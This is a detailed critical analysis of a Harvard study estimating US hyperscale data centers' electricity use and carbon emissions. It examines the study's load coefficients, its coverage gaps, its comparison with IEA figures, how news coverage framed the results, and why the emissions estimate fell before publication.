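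Guidi and colleagues write in one part of the supplement that they had floor areas for all 403 sites, but in another that a few were missing and that they filled them in with the average for the balancing authority. Their table of densities by climate covers only 387 sites. These gaps have almost no effect on the electricity total, because the calculation uses floor area only for the six sites with modeled capacities, but they slightly weaken the density check.

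The climate table was meant as a further check on the model, but it is a weak one because almost all the capacities came from Baxtel and only six came from the model. If the climate input had distorted the modeled capacities, densities might have been very different in hot and cold places. The medians were nearly identical: 1,550 watts per square meter in places that are hot all year, 1,600 in places with hot summers and 1,540 in cold places.

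### What outsiders can rerun

Because a data use agreement keeps the site records private, nobody outside the team can see which buildings passed the imagery review or which 272 records were excluded.

The public code covers the rest of the work, including the capacity model, the emissions calculation and the charts. It comes with a file that records how the team split the sites for testing. Other people can use the synthetic dataset to run the whole program and check that it works as described.

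It is less useful for checking the results. Guidi and colleagues say that the synthetic data keep the "marginal distributions" of the main variables, so capacities and floor areas, for example, each have about the same spread as in the real data. This does not guarantee that larger buildings have larger capacities, which is the relationship the model depends on, so someone who fits the model to the synthetic data should not expect the same R² scores. One of the published scripts, "reproduce_model.py", only reads the file of test splits and reports information about the validation.

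Readers can redo much of the later arithmetic from the published totals. They can work back from a state's electricity use to its total capacity, then try a different load coefficient. They can also recalculate the emissions for each balancing authority, because the Environmental Protection Agency's power plant data are public.

A researcher could use the same totals to test some of the capacities without breaking the agreement. In states with few sites, a state total is close to a figure for individual buildings. Nebraska, Oklahoma and Illinois have eight sites each in the sample, and Wyoming has two, with a combined capacity of about 240 MW. The researcher could look for the large data centers in one of these states, estimate their capacities from permits and cooling equipment, and compare the sum with the team's figure. They would have to guess which buildings the team had included, but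 this might not be difficult in Wyoming because the sample has only two sites there.

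## How one electricity figure became a range

The site capacities, nearly all from Baxtel, limit the estimate to about 141 TWh, the amount the 403 sites would have used at full load all year. Guidi and colleagues' national total is this maximum multiplied by the load coefficient, *u*, so raising *u* by 0.01 adds about 1.4 TWh. The table gives the results for the four values of *u* in the June preprint, including the annual use of a median 36 MW site in gigawatt-hours (GWh, thousands of megawatt-hours).

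| Load coefficient (*u*) | One 36 MW site (GWh) | All 403 sites, average draw (MW) | All 403 sites, annual use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 151 | 7,700 | 67.7 |
| 0.58 (central) | 183 | 9,300 | 81.8 |
| 0.663 | 209 | 10,700 | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | 221 | 11,300 | 98.6 |

The team took the coefficients from other researchers' models of servers and buildings, so the accuracy of the range depends on those models and how the team applied them.

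### One coefficient in February

The February draft's single figure, 93.66 TWh, came from a coefficient of 0.663, which Guidi and colleagues called the "average annual uptime, or utilization rate". The same coefficient gives a slightly lower figure in the June preprint, so the team probably changed the capacities slightly in between.

"Uptime" is a confusing name for this number because it usually means the share of the time that a data center is available to its users, which operators try to keep well above 99%. The formula uses the average draw, and a site can be available all year while drawing half its capacity. By June the team had switched to "facility-load coefficient", a clumsier but more accurate term.

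By June the team had concluded that the load coefficient of 0.663 was probably too high, which would make the total too high. So although the list of sites was incomplete, the 2.10% share was not necessarily the minimum that the draft had claimed.

Guidi and colleagues describe the June preprint as a revision of an earlier submission, so journal reviewers may have prompted the change. But the supplement still gives the old median of 209 GWh per site and the old spread, with the middle half of sites using 128 to 290 GWh a year. At the central coefficient of 0.58, those limits would be about 112 and 254 GWh.

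### How the team got 0.663

The coefficient comes from two assumptions about conventional servers, those without AI chips, in the 2024 Berkeley Lab report. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that conventional servers in hyperscale data centers were working 45% of the time in 2014, rising linearly to 50% in 2027. They also assumed that an idle server drew 36% of its maximum power in 2023 and would draw 27% in 2028. Straight lines between those points give 48.8% working time and idle power at 34.2% of maximum for 2024, the values the Harvard team used.

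A server that draws its maximum for 48.8% of the hours and 34.2% of its maximum for the other 51.2% will average

(0.488 × 1) + (0.512 × 0.342) = 0.663

or about 66% of its maximum power.

Shehabi and colleagues estimated both inputs from earlier trends rather than measuring them in 2024. For working time, they followed trends from the lab's 2016 report. For idle power, they extended the decline between 2014 and 2020. Their idle values were roughly in line with one database of server tests and higher than those in another, in which recent servers idle at 20–25% of their maximum power. The second database is skewed toward unusually efficient machines, so the assumption is reasonable, but setting idle power at 25% would lower the average from 0.66 to 0.62.

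Working time matters more, and Berkeley Lab's value for working time depends on who runs the servers. For colocation data centers, Shehabi and colleagues assumed 21% in 2014 and 35% in 2027, which implies about 32% in 2024. With 32%, the same formula gives 0.55. The Harvard sample includes colocation sites that serve hyperscale companies. The hyperscale value may be right if those companies run their own servers there, but the team had no data on how busy the servers were at either kind of site.

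### Why a building runs lower than its servers

The main problem with the February estimate was that the team multiplied the buildings' capacity by 0.663, which is a share of the servers' maximum power. That would be correct if each building could deliver exactly enough electricity to run all its servers at maximum power with average cooling. Engineers provide more capacity than that to allow for hot days, contingencies and later growth.

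To estimate the effect, the team relied on a model led by Alex Newkirk, who also worked on both recent Berkeley Lab reports. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compare ways of powering new AI sites, such as connecting to the grid, burning gas on site or installing solar panels and batteries. The cost depends on how much equipment a site needs, so they first calculate its design load, the most power that the equipment must be able to deliver:

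design load = number of servers × maximum power per server × 99th-percentile PUE × 1.05

The 99th-percentile PUE is the level of overhead that the site exceeds in only 1% of the hours in a year. The 1.05 is a margin for failed components.

Their example is a site with 100,000 GPUs, in 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each. Each server draws at most 8.5 kW during AI training, so together they need up to 106 MW. Adding the cooling and the 5% margin brings the design load to about 131 MW, which implies a 99th-percentile PUE of about 1.17.

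The site's average draw is well below its design load. The servers average 7.3 kW each, or 91 MW in all, and cooling takes less power on a typical day than on the hottest ones. If the average PUE were 1.08, the whole site would draw about 99 MW, or 75% of its design load. This assumes the servers train AI models around the clock. Conventional servers are idle about half the time, so a building full of them would draw a smaller share. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues explain in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* that companies have to pay for enough equipment to meet the theoretical peak, even if some of it sits idle in normal operation.

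### From 0.663 to 0.58

The Harvard team cites Newkirk's public software as the source of four coefficients:

| Servers | Building sized for rated maximum | Building sized for measured maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| AI training | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A server's rated maximum is the figure on the manufacturer's specification sheet, and its measured maximum is the most it draws in tests. The eight-GPU server in Newkirk's model, built around Nvidia's H100 chip, has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. Shehabi and colleagues list nine AI training tests on such servers, and the highest reading was 8.76 kilowatts. An engineer who plans for the rated maximum will install about 20% more capacity than one who plans for the 8.5 kilowatts in the model. The servers draw the same power either way, so the load coefficient is lower when more capacity is installed.

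Newkirk and colleagues' paper covers only AI training sites. Guidi and colleagues say that the conventional-server values come from the same modeling with Berkeley Lab's parameters, and the numbers support this. In the AI training case, servers average 7.3 kilowatts, or 0.859 of their measured maximum of 8.5, while the coefficient for the building is 0.751. The allowance for hot-day cooling and failed components therefore multiplies the server figure by about 0.874. Multiplying the old 0.663 by 0.874 gives 0.58.

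The central coefficient thus appears to be the February coefficient reduced by about an eighth to account for the building's spare capacity. This improves the estimate by correcting a known error, but it doesn't change the assumptions about the servers. If hyperscale servers are busier than Berkeley Lab assumes, the February and June figures are both too low.

The 0.48 also seems to be based on AI servers. The ratio between the two conventional values is 0.83, which matches both the ratio between the two AI training values and 8.5 divided by 10.2. If the modelers reused that ratio, the 14 TWh difference between the study's lowest and central estimates depends on how far one model of AI server's power draw falls below its specification. The gap could be larger or smaller for conventional servers.

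Newkirk's design formula also has no term for growth. It describes a building with all its servers installed, but a hyperscale site may open with much of its space empty and fill up over several years. A site with a third of its racks empty would draw roughly a third less than the model predicts. Guidi and colleagues list room for future computers among the reasons load falls below capacity, but the published formula allows only for hot days and contingencies. So 0.58 could still be too high, especially in a year when companies were opening many sites.

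Berkeley Lab's own rule of thumb for buildings is lower too. To convert annual electricity use into power demand in the 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues assumed that data centers use 50% of their capacity. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues kept the 50% figure, citing high redundancy requirements and maintenance needs, but warned that the real figure "is not well documented". At 50%, the 403 sites would have used about 70 TWh, close to the bottom of the Harvard team's range.

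The two percentages may not measure the same thing, however. Smith and colleagues apply theirs to interconnection capacity, the maximum power a company requests from the utility or grid operator. They distinguish this from nameplate capacity, which covers only the computing equipment. The Harvard team's facility capacity includes cooling, so it should be closer to interconnection capacity than to nameplate capacity. But a company can request more power than its installed equipment can use, so a coefficient of 0.58 for facility capacity could be consistent with 0.50 for interconnection capacity.

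### How the team chose the other scenarios

In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues say they give a range mainly because of the conversion from server figures to building figures. They say that applying server utilization directly to facility capacity overstates the load by about 9 to 18 percentage points. The two conventional values, 0.58 and 0.48, are about 8 and 18 points below 0.663.

Guidi and colleagues took 0.48 as the low scenario, which assumes conventional servers in buildings sized for rated power. The central scenario, 0.58, assumes the same servers in buildings sized for measured power. They present no evidence that hyperscale companies generally use either approach, but they prefer 0.58 because it agrees with both the Newkirk model and a separate calculation based on PUE.

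The team kept 0.663 "for continuity with prior bottom-up estimates", although it now says this figure probably overstates the load. Readers can use it to compare the June results with the February draft. It has little value as a scenario, since the team considers it a mistake to apply this server figure to a building's capacity. Dropping it would not change the range, because 0.70 sets the upper end.

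The top scenario is meant to represent a fleet with a lot of AI training. Guidi and colleagues chose 0.70 because it falls between Newkirk's two values for AI training sites, 0.62 and 0.75, but they applied it to all 403 sites, most of which probably also did other work. If every building is sized for measured power, with a coefficient of 0.58 for conventional computing and 0.75 for AI training, about 70% of the total capacity would have to be devoted to training for the average to reach 0.70. If every building is sized for rated power, the average cannot reach 0.70, because even a fleet that did only training would be at 0.62.

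The AI training values are somewhat high for real sites. Newkirk and colleagues assume that the servers train continuously, all 8,760 hours of the year, with only small random variation. They call this an idealization and use it as a demanding test of a site's power supply. Berkeley Lab assumes that AI training servers work 80% of the time and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. With those assumptions, Newkirk's higher coefficient falls from 0.75 to about 0.64. Inference servers, which run finished models to answer users' requests, would lower it further, because in Berkeley Lab's 2024 report they work only 40% of the time.

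Another model also suggests that 0.70 is hard to reach. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 10 MW facility with 2,840 AI servers. Its average load is about 1.2 MW plus 5.9 MW multiplied by the servers' average utilization, so the facility draws about 7.1 MW when every server is fully busy. Averaging 70% of capacity would require server utilization of more than 98%, while averaging 58% would require about 78%. The comparison is rough because the 10 MW is the sum of the chips' rated power, with no allowance for cooling.

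If the capacities are right, 0.70 is therefore a cautious upper value for the 2024–25 fleet. Guidi and colleagues say public evidence suggests there were relatively few AI-specialized sites in that period. The top scenario may become more realistic as companies build more such sites.

### The PUE check

The team's second reason for choosing 0.58 is what it calls an independent check. It covers the eight balancing authorities with the most hyperscale load, which together account for about 91% of the electricity in the central scenario. For each one, the team calculated

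*u* = 0.59 × PUE / 1.30

The 0.59 is another estimate of average server power. The team started from the calculation behind 0.663 but assumed that a working server draws 85% of its rated maximum instead of all of it:

(0.488 × 0.85) + (0.512 × 0.342) = 0.59

Multiplying by the region's average PUE adds cooling and other overhead, which turns the servers' average power into the building's. Dividing by 1.30 accounts for the building's capacity being larger than the servers' maximum. For PJM, where the team used a PUE of 1.32, the result is

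0.59 × 1.32 / 1.30 = 0.60

The results for the other regions range from 0.54 on the Pacific coast, where cooling is easy, to 0.64 in Texas. The average, weighted by each region's load, is 0.59, almost the same as the central coefficient.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. The weighted average PUE of the eight regions is 1.29, so multiplying by PUE and dividing by 1.30 nearly cancel out, and the server figure of 0.59 becomes a building coefficient of 0.59. The regional PUE values raise or lower the estimates for individual regions but have almost no effect on the national result.

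The result therefore depends on the 1.30, which Guidi and colleagues call "illustrative" and do not derive from data on real buildings. It is also hard to reconcile with their own argument about spare capacity. In the formula, 1.30 is the ratio of the building's capacity to the servers' maximum power, so it has to cover cooling as well as any margins. But PJM's average PUE is already 1.32. A building there with a ratio of 1.30 could not run all its servers at full power on an average day, and the shortfall would be larger on the hottest day. It would also be larger in Texas, where the average PUE is 1.42.

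Newkirk's design formula gives a higher ratio, at least 1.39 (1.32 × 1.05) for a PJM site, even if the overhead never rose above its average. The region's coefficient would then be at most 0.56, and lower once the design allowed for hot days.

The 1.30 could also be a margin on top of the cooling, which fits the team's description of it as a multiplier for "design-contingency and headroom". Cooling should then appear in both the building's average load and its capacity, so PUE roughly cancels out of the formula. The coefficient becomes 0.59 divided by 1.30, or 0.45, which would put the national total at about 64 TWh, below the team's lowest scenario.

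Guidi and colleagues did test other inputs, but all of them push the coefficient up:

| Server figure | Ratio of 1.20 | Ratio of 1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.663 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The highest of these corresponds to about 100 TWh, slightly above the top of the published range. The team argues against using 0.663 here because it would count the contingency margin twice. It did not try any ratio above 1.30, although its description of how engineers size buildings suggests higher ratios. A ratio of 1.40 would give 0.54, and 1.50 would give 0.51. The team's main-case value happens to be the one in its table that best matches 0.58.

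The 85% adjustment also means that the team compares its result with the wrong coefficient. The adjustment expresses the servers' average power as a share of their rated maximum, so the formula describes a building sized for rated power. Newkirk's coefficient for such a building with conventional servers is 0.48, but the team uses 0.58, the coefficient for a building sized for measured power. The confusion is understandable because the preprint uses the label "measured-max" in both places. Switching to measured power raises the coefficient in Newkirk's values because it shrinks the building's capacity, but lowers it in the PUE check because it reduces the servers' draw.

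The check also isn't independent in the usual sense. It reuses Berkeley Lab's 48.8% and 34.2%, which the team used to get 0.663 and which seem to underlie Newkirk's 0.58. The PUE values come from Lei and Masanet's model, which Newkirk and colleagues also use for cooling. Lei, Masanet and Newkirk all coauthored the 2024 Berkeley Lab report. They are leading researchers and their inputs may well be good, but calculations that share inputs tend to agree even when the inputs are wrong.

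The team calls the check a "back-of-envelope calculation" and describes the result as an order-of-magnitude calibration. The check is adequate for that purpose, since it rules out a coefficient of 0.1 and makes 0.9 look unlikely. But it is too rough to show whether 0.50 or 0.65 is the better choice, a difference of about 21 TWh in the electricity estimate.

### What kind of range this is

Guidi and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios behind the 68–99 TWh range, so it is not a statistical margin of error. A margin of error comes with a probability, such as a 95% chance that the method produces a range containing the true value. Their method gives no basis for treating 82 TWh as more likely than 75, or for judging how surprising 65 or 105 would be.

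Guidi and colleagues write that the scenarios "together bracket the uncertainty" in converting capacity to load. This claim is too strong, given the sources they cite. Newkirk's higher coefficient for AI training, 0.75, would give about 106 TWh if applied to every site, though that is an extreme case in which every site only trains AI models. A coefficient below 0.48 is easier to imagine, since it would only require some racks to be empty in buildings sized for rated power.

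Each scenario also scales every site's electricity use by a single coefficient, so Virginia accounts for about a quarter of the total in all four and the ranking of states never changes. The range therefore does not show how uncertain the state figures are relative to one another. If Ohio's data centers were newer and emptier than Oregon's, for example, the gap between the two states would be wider than in any of the team's scenarios.

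Using the regional coefficients from the team's PUE check, instead of one value for all regions, would lower Oregon's total from 11 TWh to a little over 10 and raise Texas's from 4.6 to about 5.1. But those differences are probably exaggerated, because the check uses the same 1.30 everywhere. Engineers in Texas would install more capacity to handle the heat, which would bring the Texas coefficient back down. Given this uncertainty, using a single value is defensible.

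Even a small amount of metering would improve on the four scenarios. If the load coefficient typically varies by about 0.12 from site to site, annual readings from 25 randomly chosen sites would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.05, with 95% confidence. The resulting interval would be less than half as wide as the current range and, unlike that range, would have a stated confidence level.

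## What the 68–99 TWh range covers and leaves out

The team's four scenarios use the same 403 sites, the same capacities and the same 8,760 hours. Only the load coefficient differs, so the 68–99 TWh range shows how much the total depends on that assumption. An error in any other input would move the whole range up or down.

| Possible error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The list is missing some hyperscale sites | Too low for the industry, no effect on the figure for the 403 sites |
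| Some listed capacities cover only the computers | Too low |
| Some listed capacities come from plans or optimistic announcements | Too high |
| Some sites opened partway through the year | Too high |
| Some sites expanded during the year | Too high or too low, depending on when Baxtel recorded the capacity |
| Some buildings were still filling up with servers | Too high |

The estimate could be too high or too low for the 403 sites it covers. The National Geographic caption applies it to "all U.S. hyperscale data centers", and the missing sites could make it much too low for that larger group.

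### Sites that were new or partly empty

In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues describe all 403 sites as operating from May 2024 to April 2025 and mention no adjustment for opening dates. If a 36 MW site opened on November 1, 2024, the formula would still count a full year of use, or 183 gigawatt-hours at the central coefficient. That is about twice the 91 gigawatt-hours the site would have used in the 181 days it was open.

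Using a March 2024 building map probably kept most late openings out of the sample, but the volunteers who trace buildings for the map can include a data center that is still under construction or has no computers in it yet. If 20 of the 403 sites had opened at evenly spaced dates during the year, the central estimate would be about 2 TWh too high.

Expansions at existing sites are harder to judge because the preprint gives no date for Baxtel's capacity figures. If total capacity rose steadily by 10% over the year, figures from April 2025 would overstate the average by about 5% and figures from May 2024 would understate it by about the same amount, an error of about 4 TWh in either case.

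Partly empty buildings could have a larger effect. If a fifth of the total capacity were in buildings that were half empty on average, the 403 sites would have used about 10% less electricity than the formula gives. The central estimate would fall to about 74 TWh, still inside the published range, but the lowest estimate would fall from 68 TWh to about 61 TWh.

These errors are probably largest where the industry is growing fastest. According to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), data centers' share of Oregon's electricity use rose to about 23% within a decade, and they account for 96% of the growth in its power sales since 2020. A state with that much new load is likely to have more half-filled buildings than one with slow growth, but the team used the same coefficient everywhere.

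### What the missing sites could add

The team kept 403 of the 675 sites on Baxtel's list, or about 60%. If all 675 had been running and had the same average capacity as the 403, they would have used about 137 TWh at the central coefficient, 55 TWh more than the published figure.

This is an illustration and not an estimate, because some of the 272 dropped records may be for unbuilt sites or have the wrong address. The dropped sites may also differ in size from the ones the team kept. The gap is much smaller under other assumptions:

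| Dropped sites that were running | Average capacity (MW) | Added electricity (TWh) | New total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 272 | 39.9 | 55 | 137 |
| All 272 | 20 | 28 | 109 |
| Half | 20 | 14 | 96 |
| A quarter | 20 | 7 | 89 |

Guidi and colleagues argue in their supplement that leaving out smaller sites has "limited influence" on the total because large sites account for a disproportionate share of demand. That is true if the dropped sites are small, but they give no evidence of this in the preprint. Baxtel seems to have had no capacity figure for any of the dropped sites, in which case the team had no direct way to know their size.

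Some of the missing data centers may well be larger than average. The map matching was more likely to miss new buildings, and recent additions appear to be large, judging by the group's later list. The water study by Guidi and Dominici covers 69 more sites than the electricity study and about 3,900 MW more capacity, or about 57 MW per extra site. Expansions at the original sites could explain part of that increase, so the true average for the added sites may be lower.

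Missing sites also make the geographic results less certain. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa account for about 48 of the 82 TWh in the central scenario, and Guidi and colleagues write that these states probably have a similarly dominant share nationally. If hyperscale sites used 120 TWh in total, as the preprint suggests, the four states would need more than 12 of the missing 38 TWh to keep their majority. They could fall short if companies have been building mainly in other states.

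### Lower bound or "massive undercount"?

In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues say they no longer call their total a lower bound because they could not tell whether it was too high or too low overall. Incomplete coverage makes the total too low, but the load coefficient could shift it in either direction.

This reasoning is correct for the 403 sites, since they may have used less than 68 TWh. Whether it holds for the industry depends on how much capacity is missing. If the missing sites would add only 10% to the total capacity, 82 TWh would be too high for the industry whenever the true load coefficient was below 0.53, which is quite possible given that Berkeley Lab's rule of thumb is 0.50. But if all 272 dropped sites were running and of average size, 82 TWh would be too high only if the true coefficient was below 0.35, well under any value the team considered.

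Emily Atkin, who writes the climate newsletter Heated, took a much stronger view on the day the paper came out. She called its emissions figure "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount", and her article's subtitle cites the 272 sites that the researchers left out. She does not blame the team, and calls the study "a great start". She blames Congress and state governments for letting technology companies disclose so little.

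Atkin is probably right that the figure is an undercount, if it is meant to cover all hyperscale data centers. The list is incomplete, at least some of the missing sites were presumably running, and only a fairly large error in the load coefficient would offset their electricity use. The word "massive" is harder to support, because she also writes that nobody knows how many hyperscale data centers the country has, and the size of the undercount can't be determined without that number.

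The 31 million metric tons of carbon dioxide that Atkin calls too low is the top of the published range and assumes that every site draws 70% of its capacity. The central figure is 25.7 million. If the true load is closer to 58%, the missing sites would have to add about 21% to total capacity to bring emissions up to 31 million tons, assuming they are on similar grids. They may add more than that, but the 31 million figure would already include part of the undercount she describes.

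### The comparison with the International Energy Agency

Guidi and colleagues had one outside figure for the size of the industry, from *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. They take from it a total of about 200 TWh for all US data centers in 2024, with hyperscale sites using about 60% of that, or 120 TWh. Their own total is 56% of 120 TWh in the lowest scenario, 68% in the central one and 82% in the highest.

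The researchers use this comparison to estimate that their sample covers 56–82% of the electricity used by US hyperscale sites, and to describe their dataset as "broadly consistent in scale" with the agency's figure.

Each of these conclusions assumes the other. Reading 68% as the sample's coverage assumes that the 403 sites really used 82 TWh. The percentage could support the 82 TWh estimate only if another source showed that these sites account for about 68% of hyperscale electricity use. The team has no such source, so it can't use the ratio both to measure coverage and to support the estimate.

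The percentages can't all be right, because every scenario uses the same list of sites and so must cover the same share of the industry. The calculated share rises from 56% to 82% only because the assumed load rises.

The comparison also does little to show which load coefficient is right, because the missing sites could make up the difference in every case. The last column below gives the average capacity they would need, if all 272 were running at the same load as the rest:

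| Load coefficient (*u*) | 403 sites (TWh) | Share of 120 TWh | Capacity needed per missing site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 67.7 | 56% | 46 |
| 0.58 | 81.8 | 68% | 28 |
| 0.663 | 93.5 | 78% | 17 |
| 0.70 | 98.6 | 82% | 13 |

The missing sites would be a little larger than those in the sample if they averaged 46 MW, and much smaller if they averaged 13 MW. Both are possible. The comparison would have revealed a serious problem only if the estimate for the 403 sites had exceeded 120 TWh, which would require a load coefficient above 0.85.

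The comparison would be far more useful with an independent measure of coverage, the simplest being the share of sites. If the 403 sites are 60% of the industry by capacity as well as by number, they should have used about 72 of the 120 TWh, which implies a load coefficient of 0.51. If only half of the dropped sites were running, the sample's coverage rises to 75% and the implied coefficient to 0.64. The team's central value lies between these two coefficients, and the preprint doesn't report how many of the dropped sites were running.

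The 120 TWh is also uncertain. The IEA's own estimate for all US data centers in 2024 was about 180 TWh and Berkeley Lab's was 192, both below the 200 in the preprint. With the same 60% share, hyperscale use would be about 108 TWh by the IEA's figure and 115 by Berkeley Lab's. The central estimate would then be 76% or 71% of hyperscale use, and the highest scenario up to 91%.

The 60% share could be a larger source of error, because organizations define hyperscale differently. The Harvard team includes colocation buildings that serve large cloud companies. If the IEA counts those buildings in a separate category, the two figures cover different sets of sites. Guidi and colleagues acknowledge that the IEA's way of separating hyperscale use from the total adds uncertainty. They also compare a calendar year with a period that starts and ends four months later, but the difference is probably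 only a few percent.

### How the range turned into "as much as Michigan"

To match Michigan's roughly 100 TWh, the 403 sites would have had to draw an average of 71% of their capacity, slightly more than the team assumed in its highest scenario.

The looser comparison first appeared in the June preprint, where Guidi and colleagues call the electricity use of Indiana, Michigan and Tennessee "comparable" to the sites' total. Dominici was more careful in her November post, writing that the upper estimate "approaches" the use of those three states. But the next sentence says "That is about 1.8% of all US electricity", which is the share for the central estimate; the share for the upper estimate is 2.2%. A reader could easily conclude that Michigan uses about 1.8% of US electricity.

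Harvard's press release opens with Brownstein's statement that the data centers "use as much electricity as entire U.S. states". This is true in all four scenarios, but it gives readers little idea of the amount because it doesn't name a state or include the range.

Reporters compared the sites' electricity use with a state's, and most left out the range. The summary of McRae (2026), *US data centers are burning through as much electricity as entire states*, puts the sites' use level with Michigan's, which fits only the top scenario. The summary line of Udinmwen (2026), *So much for green AI*, describes the 403 sites as "burning more power than Michigan", which is not true in any of the four scenarios. Young (2026), in *Study*, uses the more accurate "nearly as much power as Michigan", although the 18% gap in the central scenario is fairly large for "nearly".

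The headline of Shah (2026), which begins *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin*, also names Michigan and Indiana, as if the three states used the same amount. Wisconsin uses roughly 70 TWh a year, close to the study's lowest scenario, while the other two are close to its highest. The three states happen to span nearly the whole published range, but readers can't tell that from the headline unless they know how much electricity each state uses.

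Comparisons with homes also leave out the uncertainty. Fortune describes the 82 TWh as enough for nearly 8 million homes. At the same use per home, the full range would cover about 6.5 to 9.5 million. A headline such as "Between two-thirds and nearly all of Michigan's electricity" would have been as easy to understand as the published ones and would have shown how uncertain the estimate is.

### What has grown since April 2025

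Several headlines also describe electricity use in the present tense, though the estimate covers a year that ended in April 2025. Guidi and Dominici both warn that use could be much higher by now, but neither estimates how much higher.

The group's water study, which runs to March 2026, gives a rough idea of how much electricity use has grown since the electricity study. At the central load coefficient, its 472 sites would use about 102 TWh a year, a quarter more than the 403 sites and about as much as Michigan. The headlines may therefore be closer to the truth for 2026 than for the year the electricity study covers. But the industry's use could have grown by well under a quarter, because some of the added sites may be older ones.

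Figures for all US data centers are even harder to compare. Noone (2026) reports in *'It's truly staggering'* that the country had more than 4,000 data centers with about 50,000 MW of capacity by the end of 2025. In its 2024 preprint, the Harvard group counted about 29,300 MW at an estimated 78% of the country's sites, which suggests a total of about 38,000 MW if the uncounted sites were of similar size. Noone's total is about a third higher and dates from 16 months later. A good part of the increase must come from differences in how the sources count, because they also imply that the number of data centers rose from about 2,700 to more than 4,000, and companies are unlikely to have opened 1,300 data centers in that time.

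Electricity use may also have grown faster or slower than capacity, since more AI training would raise the load coefficient and new, partly empty buildings would lower it. The team would need to know the mix of work and how full the buildings are to update its estimate properly. It had neither piece of information for the original 403 sites.

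## Why the carbon estimate fell before publication while the electricity estimate did not

The last step of the study converts electricity use into carbon dioxide emissions. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues estimated that supplying the 403 sites emitted 44.6 million metric tons in the central scenario. In the published paper, the estimate is 25.7 million, or 42% less, although the electricity estimate is still about 82 TWh. The team must therefore have changed how it converts electricity use into emissions.

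### How the team matched data centers to power plants

Guidi and colleagues started with a map of balancing authority regions from WattTime, a nonprofit that tracks greenhouse gas emissions. They assigned each data center and power plant to a region by location. They had used the same map and matching in their 2024 preprint.

The power plant data came from eGRID, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database of each plant's fuel, annual generation and emissions. The June preprint uses 4,819 plants from the edition with 2023 data.

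To see how sharing the load in proportion to annual generation works, suppose a region has three plants and a data center there uses 100 GWh a year:

| Plant | Annual generation (GWh) | Share of generation | Electricity assigned to the data center (GWh) | Emission rate (g/kWh) | Emissions (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,000 | 20% | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Gas | 4,000 | 40% | 40 | 400 | 16,000 |
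| Nuclear | 4,000 | 40% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 360 (average) | 36,000 |

Dividing 36,000 tons by 100 GWh gives the region's carbon intensity, 360 grams per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh). Every data center in the region gets this intensity and the region's fuel mix. Since 60% of the region's generation is from fossil fuels, 60% of each data center's electricity counts as fossil.

### The two versions side by side

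The published figures below come from Dominici, except for the carbon intensity, which is her emissions figure divided by the electricity estimate.

| | June preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all scenarios (TWh) | 68–99 | 68–99 |
| Share from fossil fuels | 54% | 54% |
| Share from gas | 38% | 38% |
| Share from coal | 15% | 15% |
| Emissions, central scenario (million tons) | 44.6 | 25.7 |
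| Emissions, all scenarios (million tons) | 37–54 | 21–31 |
| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 545 | About 314 |
| Demand in regions dirtier than the US average | 90% | About a quarter |

The emissions estimate had already fallen once, between February and June. In the February draft, Guidi and colleagues estimated more than 52 million tons, at a carbon intensity of about 561 g/kWh, 52% above a national average of 369. The lower load coefficient explains most of that first drop, and newer eGRID data explain the rest. Neither change can account for the second drop, which was much larger.

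The lower carbon estimate also reversed one of the study's main findings. In June, the estimated carbon intensity of the data centers' electricity was about 48% above the US average of 370 g/kWh. Guidi and colleagues said this probably reflected the concentration of hyperscale sites in regions with dirtier grids. The lower estimate, 314 g/kWh, is about 15% below that average, and roughly three-quarters of the demand is in regions no dirtier than the country as a whole.

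The February draft equated its total with 1.10% of US carbon dioxide emissions in 2023. On the same basis, the published central figure is about 0.54%. The sites therefore account for a much smaller share of the country's emissions than of its electricity, partly because cars, furnaces and factories also emit carbon dioxide.

The revision also changes the comparison with the 2018 estimate of 10.5 million tons. In the June preprint, the increase was 3.5 to 5 times. Kobie (2026), in *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, reports an increase of two to three times, which fits the published range, but she writes "three times" in her opening line. The published central figure is 2.4 times the 2018 estimate.

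### Which figure fits the fuel mix?

Because both versions have the same fuel mix, it is possible to check which emissions figure agrees with it. US coal plants typically emit about 1,000 to 1,050 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and gas plants about 400 to 440. Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants emit essentially none while running. With 38% gas and 15% coal, the average should therefore be between

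(0.38 × 400) + (0.15 × 1,000) = 302 g/kWh

and

(0.38 × 440) + (0.15 × 1,050) = 325 g/kWh

The published intensity of 314 falls in the middle of this range, while the June figure of 545 is far above it. If 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels and the average was 545, each kilowatt-hour of fossil electricity would have produced about 1,010 grams. That would be reasonable if nearly all the fossil electricity came from coal, but the preprint attributes more than two-thirds of it to gas.

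Berkeley Lab's 2024 report also supports the lower carbon estimate. It put 2023 emissions from all US data centers at 61 million tons and their electricity use at 176 TWh, which is about 347 g/kWh. The locations and methods differ, so an exact match would be surprising, but the published estimate's 10% gap is much easier to explain than the earlier estimate's gap of nearly 60%.

The June figures for individual states are also hard to believe. In the preprint's central scenario, Oregon's sites use about 11 TWh and emit 4.9 million tons, which implies a carbon intensity of about 445 g/kWh, well above the national average. Oregon gets much of its electricity from dams, but its intensity would be about that high if gas plants supplied all of its power.

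### A likely explanation

The Oregon result suggests that the team may have mistakenly applied the average emission rate of fuel-burning plants to all the electricity. This would make a region with many dams and a few gas plants look as if it ran entirely on gas. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, not the team's account.

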